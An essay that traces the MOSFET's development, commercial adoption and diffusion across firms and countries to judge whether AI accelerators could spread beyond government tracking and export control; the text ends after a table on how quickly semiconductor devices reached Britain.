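# What the spread of the MOSFET predicts about the spread and control of AI accelerators

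## What is being compared, and what it means to lose control of hardware

The MOSFET, or metal–oxide–semiconductor field-effect transistor, is a microscopic electronic switch. Engineers at Bell Laboratories built the first working one at the end of the 1950s. Nearly every computer chip is now made of MOSFETs, including AI accelerators, the chips companies use to train and run advanced AI. Over some sixty years, the MOSFET went from a laboratory device to being so common that no government could track who has one.

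Many proposals for governing advanced AI depend on knowing who holds the accelerators, or on keeping them out of certain hands. If accelerators become as ordinary as transistors, those proposals will stop working. Using the MOSFET's history to forecast whether that will happen requires care, because the two devices are different kinds of thing, and "spread" and "control" each have several meanings.

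### From switch to accelerator

The "MOS" in MOSFET stands for metal, oxide and semiconductor, the transistor's three layers. The bottom layer is silicon, a semiconductor, which means engineers can adjust how well it carries current. A thin insulating film of oxide covers the silicon, and an electrode called the gate, originally made of metal, sits on top of the oxide. Two contacts, the source and the drain, lie in the silicon on either side of the gate. With no voltage on the gate, almost no current passes between them. In the most common type, raising the voltage past a threshold creates an electric field that draws electrons to the surface of the silicon, just under the oxide. The electrons form a thin conducting channel from source to drain, which switches the transistor on. Because the oxide insulates the gate, keeping the transistor on takes almost no current. *13 Sextillion & Counting*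 (Laws, 2018), a history for the Computer History Museum, lists small size, low cost and low energy use as the advantages of MOS transistors over the older bipolar kind.

One switch does very little by itself. The earliest transistors were separate parts, centimetres across, which engineers wired together one at a time to make devices such as radios. The integrated circuit, or chip, came about a decade later. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2023) describes it as transistors and other circuit parts combined in one package. Four MOSFETs on a chip can be connected to make a logic gate whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. With enough of these gates, a designer can build circuits that add and multiply numbers, and eventually a whole processor.

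An AI accelerator is a chip with most of its transistors devoted to one kind of arithmetic. Training or running a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are big grids of numbers. Each multiplication breaks down into many small calculations, most of which are independent and can run at the same time. An ordinary processor has a modest number of powerful cores, the units that carry out instructions, while an accelerator has thousands of simpler ones working in parallel (*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026). The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Manufacturers package the finished chip with memory and mount it on a board, and the boards go into racks in a data centre.

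### Four levels of comparison

An accelerator contains MOSFETs roughly as a house contains bricks. Brick sales don't directly predict who will own houses, so it helps to say which of four levels of hardware a comparison concerns: the component (a single transistor), the chip, the machine (a computer, or a data centre full of them) or the factory that makes the chips.

Control can fail at one of these levels and hold at another. At a meeting in December 1992, American and Russian computer specialists considered which parts of a supercomputer the West could still keep from restricted countries. According to the resulting paper, *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), mass-market microprocessors were hard to control because companies had made them in volumes of 100,000 or more, tens or hundreds would fit in a suitcase, and they were on sale well outside the countries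 that ran the controls. Large finished machines were easier to control. Cray Research, the best-known supercomputer maker, had only a little over 300 of its main models installed, and keeping track of each one was fairly easy because there were so few, they came from a single supplier, and they took a lot of work to install. Chip-manufacturing technology also remained controllable, and the paper recommended making its control a high priority.

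The levels are not fully separate. IBM was advertising at the time that a cluster of its ordinary workstations had replaced a Cray at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Anyone who could buy enough uncontrolled small computers, and write or obtain the software to make them work together, could build something like the controlled large one. Goodman and his co-authors thought the software was the harder part.

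A single accelerator is as portable as the microprocessors of 1992, so it is easier to hide than a machine built from many of them. Training an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands of accelerators, with fast networking, cooling and a great deal of electrical power, in buildings that can cover several football fields, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a long study of whether governments can regulate AI through its hardware. An inspector therefore has an easier job looking for a large training run than for smuggled chips.

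### Why counting transistors does not help

The numbers are largest at the component level. By 2018 the industry had shipped some 13 sextillion transistors (13 followed by 21 zeros), nearly all of them MOS. NVIDIA says that chips of the same generation as its H100, a common yardstick for AI computing power, have over 80 billion transistors each. The total shipped by 2018 therefore equals the number of transistors in about 160 billion H100s, or around twenty for every person then alive.

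Nobody actually had an H100 then, because Nvidia did not release it until 2022. The transistors were in phones, memory cards, cars and toys, and nobody can take them out and reassemble them into something else. An accelerator's capabilities depend on how its designers arranged the transistors and on how small and fast the factory could make them, and a raw transistor count doesn't measure any of this.

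The count also depends on whether memory is included. Nvidia's newer accelerator, Rubin, has 336 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026), and its memory has about 2.5 trillion more, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*. The world's transistor output up to 2018 therefore equals about 39 billion Rubins without the memory, or fewer than 5 billion with it. This eightfold difference makes the count a poor guide to policy. Even with a perfect count, we would not know whether a million people or six companies held the hardware.

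### Three things that can spread

New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve. Few people take them up at first, then growth feeds on itself as prices fall and users copy one another, and finally it slows because almost everyone who wants the thing has it. The simplest mathematical version is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here N is the number of adopters at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate at the start, and t₀ is the time when adoption reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest. If the number of adopters doubles every year in the early phase, adoption takes about three and a half years to rise from 1 to 10 per cent of the ceiling. A government that starts to worry at that point has a little over six years before adoption reaches 90 per cent.

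The ceiling, K, is the hardest part to forecast. Early data give a reasonable estimate of the growth rate but almost no information about K, because a curve that will level off at ten thousand owners starts out looking like one that will level off at ten billion. The MOSFET's ceiling turned out to be enormous because engineers kept finding new products to put it in, but that does not mean accelerators have the same kind of ceiling.

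The use of a technology, the ownership of it and the ability to manufacture it need separate curves, because they can spread at different speeds and to different extents. Anyone who types a question into a chatbot is using accelerators, usually without owning any. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes the same distinction. It notes that people who want to run computations on AI chips must either possess them or, more commonly, rent time on them from a cloud company, and that whoever possesses the chips can generally cut the user off. Use could therefore spread to most of humanity without a loss of control. Once ownership spreads, there are more people to monitor and no single point at which everyone's access can be cut off.

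Manufacture is the slowest of the three to spread. A plant for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* stresses that the know-how for running one at an economic yield is very hard to copy. Countries can assemble computers long before they can make the chips inside them. In the early 1990s, for example, the Indian organisation C-DAC was building a parallel computer, the PARAM, around British-designed microprocessors called transputers. Nearly everyone came to use and own MOSFETs, but very few firms still make the most advanced ones. The claim that accelerators will spread like the MOSFET could therefore be true of use and ownership but not of manufacture, or it could be true of use alone.

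### When hardware counts as out of control

US export policy offers a precedent for defining loss of control. In 1995 Seymour Goodman, who had led the 1992 paper, published a study with Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart at Stanford University on which computers the United States could still usefully restrict. The government relied on the study when it loosened its export limits the next year. The General Accounting Office, which works for Congress, then examined the study. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the study treated uncontrollability as a relation between how difficult the computers are to control and how much government and industry are willing to pay to track and control them.

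Controllability seems best defined as the degree to which a government can keep an item from a given user, or know who has it, without giving up more than it is willing to. It can change because the hardware changes or because a government becomes more frightened and will give up more.

The Stanford study named six factors that affect whether computers can be controlled: computing power, ease of upgrading, physical size, the number of units sold, whether the maker sells directly or through resellers, and the price of the cheapest version. GAO objected that the study had no empirical evidence that the computers were beyond control and never worked out the costs that it called intolerable. The study also put the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand, a range so wide that an official could reach whatever conclusion was convenient. Looking at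 actual numbers for each case avoids this problem, and five measures cover most of what the cases have in common.

1. The number of makers. If one company makes an item, or a few companies in allied countries do, a handful of decisions can stop the supply. With fifty makers in twenty countries, each refusal only sends the buyer elsewhere.

2. The number of holders. This means the people and organisations that physically have the hardware, as opposed to those who rent time on it. A few hundred holders can report to a regulator, which is hardly possible with a hundred million.

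3. The ease of finding units after sale. Large machines that draw a lot of power and need the maker's engineers are easy to find. Small ones that change hands second-hand are not. The Stanford study reckoned that two years of open sale were enough to put a computer beyond control, partly because owners replace old machines and the maker may lose track of where they go. Finding a unit is also only half the job, since an inspector's visit, as GAO pointed out, verifies where a computer is and not how its owner uses it.

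4. The availability of substitutes. A substitute may be a rival's equivalent product, or a larger number of weaker units joined together, as with IBM's workstations.

5. The amount of hardware that a dangerous use needs. GAO cites a 1998 Department of Energy study of how foreign nuclear programmes could use fast computers. A country new to nuclear weapons would probably manage only simple designs, for which personal computers were adequate, so limits on powerful machines would hardly hinder it. China's programme stood to gain the most from them, particularly under a ban on nuclear tests. For AI, training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of chips, but running one copy of it takes relatively few.

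The fifth measure is awkward because it can change while the other four stay the same. If someone finds a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, hardware that was harmless last year becomes dangerous even if no chips change hands.

### Like the transistor, or like uranium

In *Three Observations*, an essay of February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that AI may turn out to be "like the transistor economically", a scientific discovery that scales well and spreads into nearly every part of the economy, until people stop thinking about it or the companies that make it, and the gains are very widely shared. He based this partly on price, saying that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, compared with a doubling every eighteen months for Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip progress. Later that year, in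 Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he called the transistor his favourite historical analogy for AI and said he expected AI to seep into every consumer and business product.

This forecast is about use, and the essay makes no prediction about who will own accelerators. Its idea of a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI fits most easily with a world in which someone other than the users holds the machines.

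In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce, whereas software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders freely. He grants that computer chips in general are everywhere and limits his claim to the specialised ones that advanced AI requires. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise proposes treating advanced AI chips the way governments treat enriched uranium.

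Aguirre thinks the chips are the more manageable of the two, because a manufacturer can build security features into a chip but not into a lump of metal. Each chip can carry a secret cryptographic key, along with a mechanism that stops the chip working outside an approved location or without a fresh licence. Phones that lock when stolen already rely on similar hardware.

The comparison is weaker on quantity. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, but nobody knows of a comparable minimum for AI. Aguirre concedes that the hardware needed for powerful AI could become "uncomfortably small", citing a study in which the cost of a given level of computing performance had fallen by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, the cost would fall to under 3 per cent of its starting level in ten years. The concentration of chip manufacturing may not last either. *Hardware-Level Governance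 of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the political opportunity it provides will not last indefinitely.

Altman and Aguirre disagree less than their analogies suggest. Both would be right if billions of people used AI every day while a few dozen organisations held the accelerators and two or three made them. Their views conflict only if AI becoming cheap to use also makes accelerators cheap to own, as happened with the MOSFET.

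### Has anyone forecast from the MOSFET before?

Apparently no one has compared the MOSFET with AI hardware to study its spread or control, though there may be an obscure exception. The best-known work on historical analogies for AI covers other technologies. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, considers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear comparison alone.

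People have used the history of the transistor to forecast how fast chips improve. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, then at the chip company Fairchild Semiconductor, tracked figures such as the cost per transistor. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) recounts that the resulting curve predicted the industry's progress so well that the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote it into its official roadmap. From then on the forecast was partly a plan, which must have helped it come true. It predicts what a chip can do for a given price, but not who will have the chip.

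The MOSFET's past can predict the accelerator's future only if whatever made the MOSFET spread is also at work on accelerators. Drawing lessons from an analogy doesn't require such a close likeness. Critics of the nuclear analogy often object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different, but Hatz replies that the analogy can still supply concepts and warnings, and that finding out a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson.

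## The MOS transistor from 1959 to universal use

The MOSFET, or MOS transistor, took about fifteen years to go from the first working device to a secure business. For most of that time, the companies best placed to make it thought, reasonably given the evidence they had, that it wasn't worth pursuing.

### A slow device that Bell did not need

Between 1925 and 1928, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed patents on a device that engineers would now recognise as a MOS transistor, though Laws finds no evidence that he ever built one. Bell Labs tried to make a similar device in the late 1930s and failed. After the war, John Bardeen, a physicist who had joined the project, suggested that electric charges concentrated at the semiconductor's surface were blocking the external field. While testing this idea in 1947, he and Walter Brattain accidentally discovered the bipolar transistor, which works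 deep in the material, away from the surface. It went on sale in the early 1950s and became the basis of the early transistor industry.

Surface charges also caused problems in bipolar transistors, so John Atalla's group at Bell Labs kept studying them. The group found that growing a layer of oxide on hot silicon left far less trapped charge where the two materials met. In 1959 Atalla and his colleague Dawon Kahng used such a layer to make the first working MOS transistor, according to *1960*, an entry in the Computer History Museum's timeline of the chip industry. The transistor was slow, and the telephone system had no pressing need for it, so Bell took it no further. Kahng wrote in a 1961 memo that the device would be easy to make and might suit integrated circuits. It did suit them, but it turned out to be very hard to make.

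Other companies could make the device because Atalla and Kahng had described it at a conference in 1960 and Bell licensed its transistor patents. The electronics company RCA had a working copy the same year. Tom Stanley, then head of integrated electronics research there, later recalled that RCA saw it as an interesting niche device, perhaps useful in hi-fi circuits and pocket calculators, but slow and no threat to the bipolar transistor. MOS work had a reputation for ending careers, so Stanley gave the project to Steven Hofstein, a new recruit who didn't yet have a career to lose. By 1962 Hofstein and Fred Heiman had built an experimental chip with sixteen MOS transistors.

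Fairchild Semiconductor, in California, had the best chance of developing MOS because it had already made two advances that MOS needed. It had invented the planar process, a way of making transistors in a flat silicon surface under a protective layer of oxide, and its co-founder Robert Noyce had worked out how to connect many such transistors on one chip. But Fairchild was busy selling bipolar chips, and no customer was asking for MOS, according to EEJournal's *A Brief History of the MOS transistor, Part 2*. Frank Wanlass, a physicist who was already obsessed with the device when he joined in 1962, did much of the early work alone. In December 1963 he left for General Microelectronics, a start-up that former Fairchild engineers had founded to make MOS chips.

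General Microelectronics released the first commercial MOS chip in 1964, a 20-bit shift register with 120 transistors (Computer History Museum, *1964*). A shift register is a small memory that moves its contents along one place at a time. The company then designed 23 custom chips for an electronic calculator that Victor Comptometer wanted to sell. It couldn't make them reliably, so the project failed, and the company failed with it. Laws thinks this set MOS back by several years.

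### The drift problem

A circuit designer needs a MOS transistor's threshold voltage to stay constant, but in the early 1960s it drifted too much for anyone to sell the transistors. Historian Ross Knox Bassett's *MOS Technology, 1963–1974* (2007) reports that a transistor's characteristics could shift by over a hundred volts with time, temperature or operating conditions.

In 1963 Gordon Moore, Fairchild's director of research, began assembling a team to study silicon and its oxide systematically. He mainly wanted better bipolar transistors, but he expected the team to look into the MOS problem as well. One member, Ed Snow, had written his doctorate on how ions move through quartz. He first guessed that the choice of gate metal mattered. Researchers usually made gates by evaporating aluminium from a hot tungsten filament, but platinum and tantalum have such high melting points that Snow had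 to evaporate them with an electron beam. The transistors he made this way were more stable, which seemed to confirm his guess. He then evaporated aluminium with the electron beam and found that those transistors were stable too, which showed that the filament had caused the instability.

Snow then deliberately contaminated some devices with sodium, lithium, magnesium or calcium. Sodium caused the largest drifts. Researchers later traced the original sodium contamination to the tungsten wire used for the filaments. The manufacturer had pushed the wire through a die lubricated with sodium, so a hot filament gave off sodium along with the aluminium.

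Sodium is harmful because it sits in the oxide as positive ions, which can move when the transistor is warm and has a voltage across it. Ions that collect next to the silicon attract electrons, as a positive voltage on the gate does, so the transistor behaves as if its gate voltage were higher. Very small amounts are enough to cause this, and sodium is in sweat, table salt and most glass.

Another part of the solution came from engineers with almost no interest in MOS. Donald Kerr and his colleagues, in the IBM division that made bipolar transistors, found that a little phosphorus on top of the oxide formed a layer of phosphosilicate glass, which reduced leakage. Jerome Eldridge and Pieter Balk, at IBM's research laboratory, then used thin layers of the same glass to make stable MOS transistors. The glass traps sodium ions before they can reach the silicon.

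The number of papers published each year in this area rose from five in 1960 to 181 in 1966, according to a bibliography that Bassett cites. Fairchild's team alone published more than two dozen between 1964 and 1967, but the company couldn't make stable devices consistently because its researchers had trouble passing what they knew to its development groups and factory.

### Told to stop

MOS had opponents inside the companies developing it. At the sizes anyone could then manufacture, MOS transistors were much slower than bipolar ones, and IBM made most of its money from large computers, which needed speed. In October 1965 IBM's Corporate Technical Committee ordered the research laboratory to halt its MOS work. The laboratory refused, and the committee could not enforce the order.

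The researchers still needed a reason for IBM to want the device, and in 1966 they settled on memory. Most computers then stored data magnetically. Memory didn't always have to be fast, and its cost mattered a lot, so a small, slow transistor suited it. Late that year Robert Dennard, one of the researchers, worked out how to store a bit with a single MOS transistor and a capacitor, a component that holds electric charge. Earlier designs had used four or six transistors per bit. IBM thought his cell too difficult for its first MOS memories, but from the 1970s it became the standard design for a computer's main memory. In 1988 the physicist C. T. Sah, who had managed the early MOS work at Fairchild, called the cell "the most abundant man-made object on this planet earth."

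By 1968 Fairchild had developed MOS chips for memory, arithmetic, calculators and customisable logic, but had found no significant customers for any of them. Bassett blames the many MOS and bipolar projects competing with each other. Moore later gave the simpler explanation that Fairchild was doing so well with bipolar chips that its managers put their effort into defending that position.

### Memory chips, calculators and the silicon gate

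The change began in 1968, when Edward Davis, the IBM manager responsible for new computer memories, decided that all of IBM's computers would use semiconductors for their main memory. The first generation would be bipolar and later ones MOS, because MOS packed three times as many bits into the same area. Carrying this out took thousands of people at five sites. IBM did the work at a plant in Vermont that was new to semiconductors and had few bipolar engineers to object. It introduced computers with MOS memory in 1972.

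Noyce and Moore made the other decision when they left Fairchild to found Intel, which would have no research laboratory and would concentrate on one or two technologies. Their main choice was the silicon gate, which engineers at Bell Labs had described but nobody had yet manufactured in quantity. The heat used to form a transistor's source and drain would have ruined a metal gate, so manufacturers had to form them first and then line the gate up over the gap between them. The gate had to overlap both sides to allow for misalignment. Silicon can survive the heat, so a silicon gate can go on first and act as the stencil for the source and drain. The parts then line up automatically, and the transistor can be smaller.

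Intel's first MOS memory chip, a 256-bit device released in 1969, did not succeed. Its second, the 1103, held 1,024 bits. Intel developed it for the computer maker Honeywell, and it became the standard memory chip for every computer company except IBM. US sales of MOS random-access memory, the kind a computer can read and overwrite, nearly tripled from $24 million in 1972 to $69 million in 1973, according to Electronics magazine's *1974 Market Forecast* (1974). By 1977 MOS had an estimated 74 per cent of the world market for semiconductor memory, according to *Semiconductor Memory Markets*, a report from the market-research firm Dataquest.

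Calculators became the other big use, much as Stanley had guessed. General Microelectronics needed 23 chips for a calculator in 1965. Rockwell needed four for a portable Sharp calculator in 1969, and in 1971 Mostek and Texas Instruments each put nearly everything on one chip. By September 1972 Texas Instruments was selling a complete calculator for $119.95, according to the Computer History Museum's *Tortoise of Transistors Wins the Race*. The microprocessor, a whole processor on one chip, dates from the same years. Its first uses were industrial, but according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan it soon spread to office equipment, home appliances and cars.

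CMOS, the kind of MOS circuit in nearly all of today's chips, took longer to spread. Wanlass invented it at Fairchild in 1963. It pairs two opposite types of MOS transistor so that one is always off when the circuit is idle, and almost no current flows except during switching. Combining both types on one chip was hard, and most firms in the 1960s didn't attempt it. The first well-known consumer product to use CMOS was the Hamilton Pulsar, a $2,100 digital watch that appeared in 1970. Battery-powered products needed CMOS first, and larger machines needed it later, when chips held so many transistors that heat became a problem.

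By 1974, in Bassett's judgement, MOS was an established commercial technology. That year Dennard and his IBM colleagues also explained why MOS, which companies had rejected for being slow, had such a long future. If engineers shrink a MOS transistor by a factor of k, it switches k times faster and each circuit uses 1/k² as much power. Since k² times as many circuits then fit in the same area, power per unit area stays the same. With k at 1.4, a chip of the same size would have twice as many transistors, run 1.4 times as fast and get no hotter.

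### When MOS overtook bipolar

The best figures for the 1970s come from Dataquest, which collected sales and prices from the manufacturers. The table combines later revisions of Dataquest's *Appendix A — Market Estimate Worksheets* (1975) with *Appendix B — Market Share Estimates* (1980), which supplies the sales for 1979. The unit estimates cover only the earlier years.

| Year | MOS sales ($ million) | Bipolar digital sales ($ million) | MOS chips sold (million) | Bipolar digital chips sold (million) |
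|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 30 | 402 | 3 | 269 |
| 1971 | 162 | 455 | 23 | 511 |
| 1973 | 562 | 908 | 126 | 1,306 |
| 1975 | 835 | 681 | 303 | 1,285 |
| 1977 | 1,516 | 1,047 | – | – |
| 1979 | 3,430 | 1,790 | – | – |

MOS moved ahead in 1975, a recession year, because its sales fell by only about 4 per cent while those of bipolar digital chips fell by 30 per cent. Bipolar was still ahead by more than four to one in number of chips. With linear chips included, which handle continuously varying signals such as sound and were mostly bipolar, MOS had 39 per cent of all chip sales in 1975 and 48 per cent in 1979. Dataquest left out companies that made chips only for themselves, the largest of which was IBM, so the true shares may have been somewhat different.

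How long the MOS transistor took to spread depends on the milestone chosen. Counting from the working device of 1959, it took five years to reach a first product, fifteen to support a viable industry, sixteen to pass bipolar digital chips in sales and a little over twenty to reach half of all chip sales. MOS now accounts for more than 99 per cent of chips. CMOS spread even more slowly, making up only 18 per cent of MOS sales fourteen years after Wanlass invented it.

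More than 36 new firms began selling semiconductors in the late 1960s and early 1970s, according to Dataquest's *Semiconductor Industry Service* (1983), and by 1980 over 160 companies worldwide were competing. Intel, the largest seller of MOS chips in 1979, had only 12 per cent of the market. Fairchild, whose researchers had found the sodium, had about 2 per cent. A government that wanted to hold MOS back in the decade when its use grew rapidly would have had to deal with dozens of suppliers in the United States, Europe and Japan. The number of companies making the most advanced chips has since shrunk to a handful.

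### How fast the price fell

Dividing Dataquest's sales by its unit figures gives an average price of about $10 for a MOS chip in 1969 and $2.75 in 1975. The average bipolar digital chip cost 53 cents in 1975. Customers paid five times as much for a MOS chip because it could do the work of many bipolar ones.

Chip prices understate the change because each chip also did more. A calculator like Sharp's took four chips in 1969 and would have needed one in 1975. At average chip prices, the cost of those chips fell from about $40 to $2.75, or nearly fifteenfold in six years. Memory improved faster. Intel's MOS memory chips went from 256 bits in 1969 to 4,096 in 1974, a sixteenfold increase. If the price of a memory chip fell as fast as the average, the price per bit fell almost sixtyfold between 1969 and 1975, or by about half every year. Both estimates are rough because the average price covers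 both memory chips and cheap watch chips, but they give a scale for Altman's figure of a tenfold yearly fall in the cost of using AI. That fall is far steeper than MOS achieved even in its best years, though it reflects better software as well as better chips.

### From 2.9 to 13 sextillion

The figure of 13 sextillion transistors by 2018 comes from one industry analyst, Jim Handy, whose estimate in 2014 had been 2.9 sextillion. Taken at face value, the total grew about four and a half times in four years, which gives

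doubling time = 4 × ln 2 / ln(13 / 2.9) ≈ 1.85 years

At that pace, more than three-quarters of all the transistors in history would have been less than four years old in 2018.

That doubling time may be too short. An updated estimate can include corrections to the old one as well as new production, so if Handy's 2014 figure was too low, the real doubling time was longer. No one seems to be keeping the count current, either. The trade association SEMI still gave the total as 13 sextillion in *Vast Universe of Transistors* (2024), but a total doubling every 1.85 years would have passed 120 sextillion by then.

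Even an accurate count would mostly measure how small transistors had become. The first commercial MOS chip, from 1964, had 120 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion, as many as about 670 million of the 1964 chips. The number on a chip doubled about every two years between the two products. If the average chip improved at roughly that rate, the number of chips sold needed to grow by only 2 or 3 per cent a year to produce Handy's totals. The total can therefore rise by a sextillion transistors even if all of them go to people who already own many.

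### What a forecaster would have predicted

In 1960 the MOS transistor was slow, and its own inventors had set it aside. Its prospects looked hardly better in 1968. After eight years of research, there had been one conspicuous, bankruptcy-like collapse, and a leading manufacturer had no significant MOS customers. Bassett thinks it was far from clear that the few firms specialising in MOS would last. A forecaster extrapolating from this record would have predicted a small niche for MOS.

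Forecasts were still poor after growth had started. The trade magazine Elektronik (1970) reported that sales were expected to grow by at least 20 per cent a year during the 1970s. According to Dataquest, chip sales grew by about 27 per cent a year from 1970 to 1979, so this was a decent guess for chips in general, but MOS sales grew by 48 per cent a year. In July 1976, with seven years of data, Dataquest forecast MOS sales of $1.7 billion for 1979, half the actual total of $3.4 billion. A stronger yen raised the dollar value of Japanese sales, but this explains only a little of the gap. Even in December 1978, Dataquest's forecast for 1979 was about a third too low.

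Simply extending the sales curve would have produced an overestimate instead. MOS sales grew 29-fold between 1969 and 1974, doubling roughly every year. Another five years at that rate would have taken them to $25 billion in 1979, seven times the actual figure. The growth rate changed, although early data are supposed to establish it even when they can't establish the ceiling.

Someone who looked at causes might have made a better forecast. General Microelectronics had found a mass use in 1965, the calculator, but couldn't manufacture the chips. Fairchild understood the physics by 1967 but had no product that customers wanted. Sales took off around 1970, when Intel and others could make stable chips in quantity and computer and calculator companies wanted to buy them. Both conditions were partly visible beforehand, in the many research papers and in IBM's 1968 decision, though an outsider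 would not have known about that decision.

Factories already produce AI accelerators reliably and customers buy all they can get, so the closer match is the MOS transistor after 1970. MOS sales grew about 34-fold between 1970 and 1979. The slow growth from 1959 to 1969 is no guide to how much time governments have.

Studying only the device that succeeded can also mislead. In the 1970s Dataquest listed magnetic bubble memory, which stored data in tiny magnetised spots, alongside the microprocessor among its emerging markets, but by 1982 it had deleted the chapter on bubble memory.

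## How transistor know-how spread between firms and countries

Bell Laboratories, which made the first bipolar and MOS transistors, belonged to AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. AT&T never became a major seller of chips. It taught other companies to make transistors and licensed its patents to them, and in 1956 it accepted a legal settlement that kept it out of most markets. This helped more chip makers get started. If it helped a lot, the transistor is a weaker guide to how accelerators will spread, because accelerator makers are not doing anything similar.

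### The symposium and the decree

In January 1949, half a year after Bell announced the transistor, the US government sued to split up AT&T, accusing it of monopolising telephone equipment, partly by refusing to license patents. According to *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021), AT&T's managers did not want to draw attention to their market power by charging a lot for the new device, so they decided to offer every company the same licence. Some of Bell's engineers liked the idea because Bell could learn from other companies' improvements.

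Bell taught the technology as well as licensing it. In April 1952, over 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium on how transistors worked and how to manufacture them. None came from the Soviet bloc, which Western export controls already shut out. More than 30 companies then took licences, each paying a $25,000 advance (about $245,000 in today's money) on royalties of 5 per cent of the selling price, later reduced to 2 per cent. Bell also published the course material, which engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's cookbook". Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, took the course. Sony, then a struggling young company, applied for a licence in 1953 and was selling a pocket radio by 1957.

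The lawsuit ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order. According to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), AT&T had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to any applicant except three large companies that already had agreements to swap patents with it. It also had to license later patents at reasonable royalties and stay out of every business other than telecommunications.

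The MOS transistor dates from 1959, so Bell's patents on it fell under the rule that required licensing at reasonable royalties. AT&T could charge for licences but not refuse them, and it could not build a general chip business of its own.

### What difference the licences made

Watzinger and his co-authors measured the effect of the decree by counting citations. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so citations give a rough count of later inventions. They compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with some 70,000 patents from other owners, each matched to a Bell patent by publication year, technology class and number of citations up to 1949. Until 1954 other companies cited the two groups about equally. In 1955, when companies could already see the settlement coming, they began to cite the Bell patents more than the comparison patents, and over about five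 years the increase came to 17 per cent. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations by 32 per cent, and large, old companies by only about 6 per cent.

There was no increase in telephone equipment, the industry that the lawsuit was about. AT&T's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from AT&T's own factories, so a free patent was little use to other companies that hoped to sell to them.

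The transistor patents show a much larger and earlier effect. Nagler and colleagues used the same method on 72 of them and found that citations by other companies rose by about 135 per cent after the 1952 symposium, relative to similar patents. There was no visible further increase after royalties ended in 1956. Access to the patents seems to have mattered more than their price, and for the transistor the decree mostly confirmed access that already existed.

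Attending the symposium helped a great deal. Citations by companies that attended rose by about 610 per cent, against 99 per cent for everyone else. But so few companies attended that two-thirds of the extra citations came from those that hadn't. A licence and the published material must have been enough for many inventors.

Nagler and his co-authors accept that no other patents are really comparable to the transistor's, so they also compared different groups of companies citing the same Bell patents. IBM, RCA and General Electric already had patent agreements with Bell, so the new licences should have changed little for them, and their citations did rise much less than other companies'. The data can't show whether the licences led to inventions that would otherwise never have happened or only sped up ones that would have happened anyway, but timing is what matters for forecasting how fast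 a technology spreads.

### Engineers who left and buyers who wanted two suppliers

Know-how also moved when people changed jobs. Texas Instruments, then a small company, hired Gordon Teal from Bell in the early 1950s and became one of the largest chip makers. William Shockley, who shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor, left Bell in 1956 to start a company in California. Eight of his employees left the next year to found Fairchild, and two of them, Noyce and Moore, left in 1968 to found Intel.

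This is the best-known account of how the industry spread, but the patent data don't show it. Former Bell inventors and the people they had worked with account for none of the increase in citations of the transistor patents. Citations probably leave out much of the knowledge these people took with them, such as how to run a furnace so that most of the chips work. Still, a company evidently did not have to hire from Bell to build on Bell's work.

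Customers also spread know-how by insisting on a second source, another manufacturer that could supply the same or an interchangeable part. A company that designs a computer around one chip is in trouble if the chip's only maker has a fire or doubles the price, so the American armed forces and the big computer companies often wanted a second supplier before they would commit to a part. To win the order, the first maker would license a competitor and hand over the masks (the stencils for printing the circuit) and the process instructions. Intel did this with its 1103 memory chip, and again in 1982, when it licensed Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) to make the processor family used in IBM's personal computer because IBM wanted two suppliers.

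Second sourcing lasted only as long as buyers could insist on it. Intel made its next major processor, the 386 of 1985, by itself, and computer makers bought it anyway. The practice had therefore faded for the most valuable processors long before anyone sold AI accelerators.

### How long Britain waited

John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971) was an early attempt to trace how semiconductor technology crossed borders. McNicol (1974), in *Book Reviews*, considered this international focus its main novelty, since earlier studies of how innovations spread had mostly been limited to the United States. The most detailed figures for a single country come from Lake (1976), in *Transnational Activity and Market Entry in the Semiconductor Industry*, a preliminary paper on Britain. Lake visited companies and searched trade journals and sales lists to find when each firm began selling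 each new type of device in Britain. The search covered over 70 firms and more than 30 innovations, about 20 of which Lake analysed closely.

The table gives the average time between a device's first commercial appearance in America and its sale in Britain by the first three firms of each kind. "British-based" includes two large foreign-owned manufacturers, Mullard and Standard Telephones and Cables.

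| Period | Devices | British-based firms (years) | US-based firms (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–58 | 4 single components | 2.06 | 3.56 |
| 1959–63 | 4 single components | 2.03 | 1.56 |
| 1964–68 | 4 bipolar circuits | 2.83 | 2.17 |
| 1969–75 | 1 MOS circuit | 2.08 | 1.89 |

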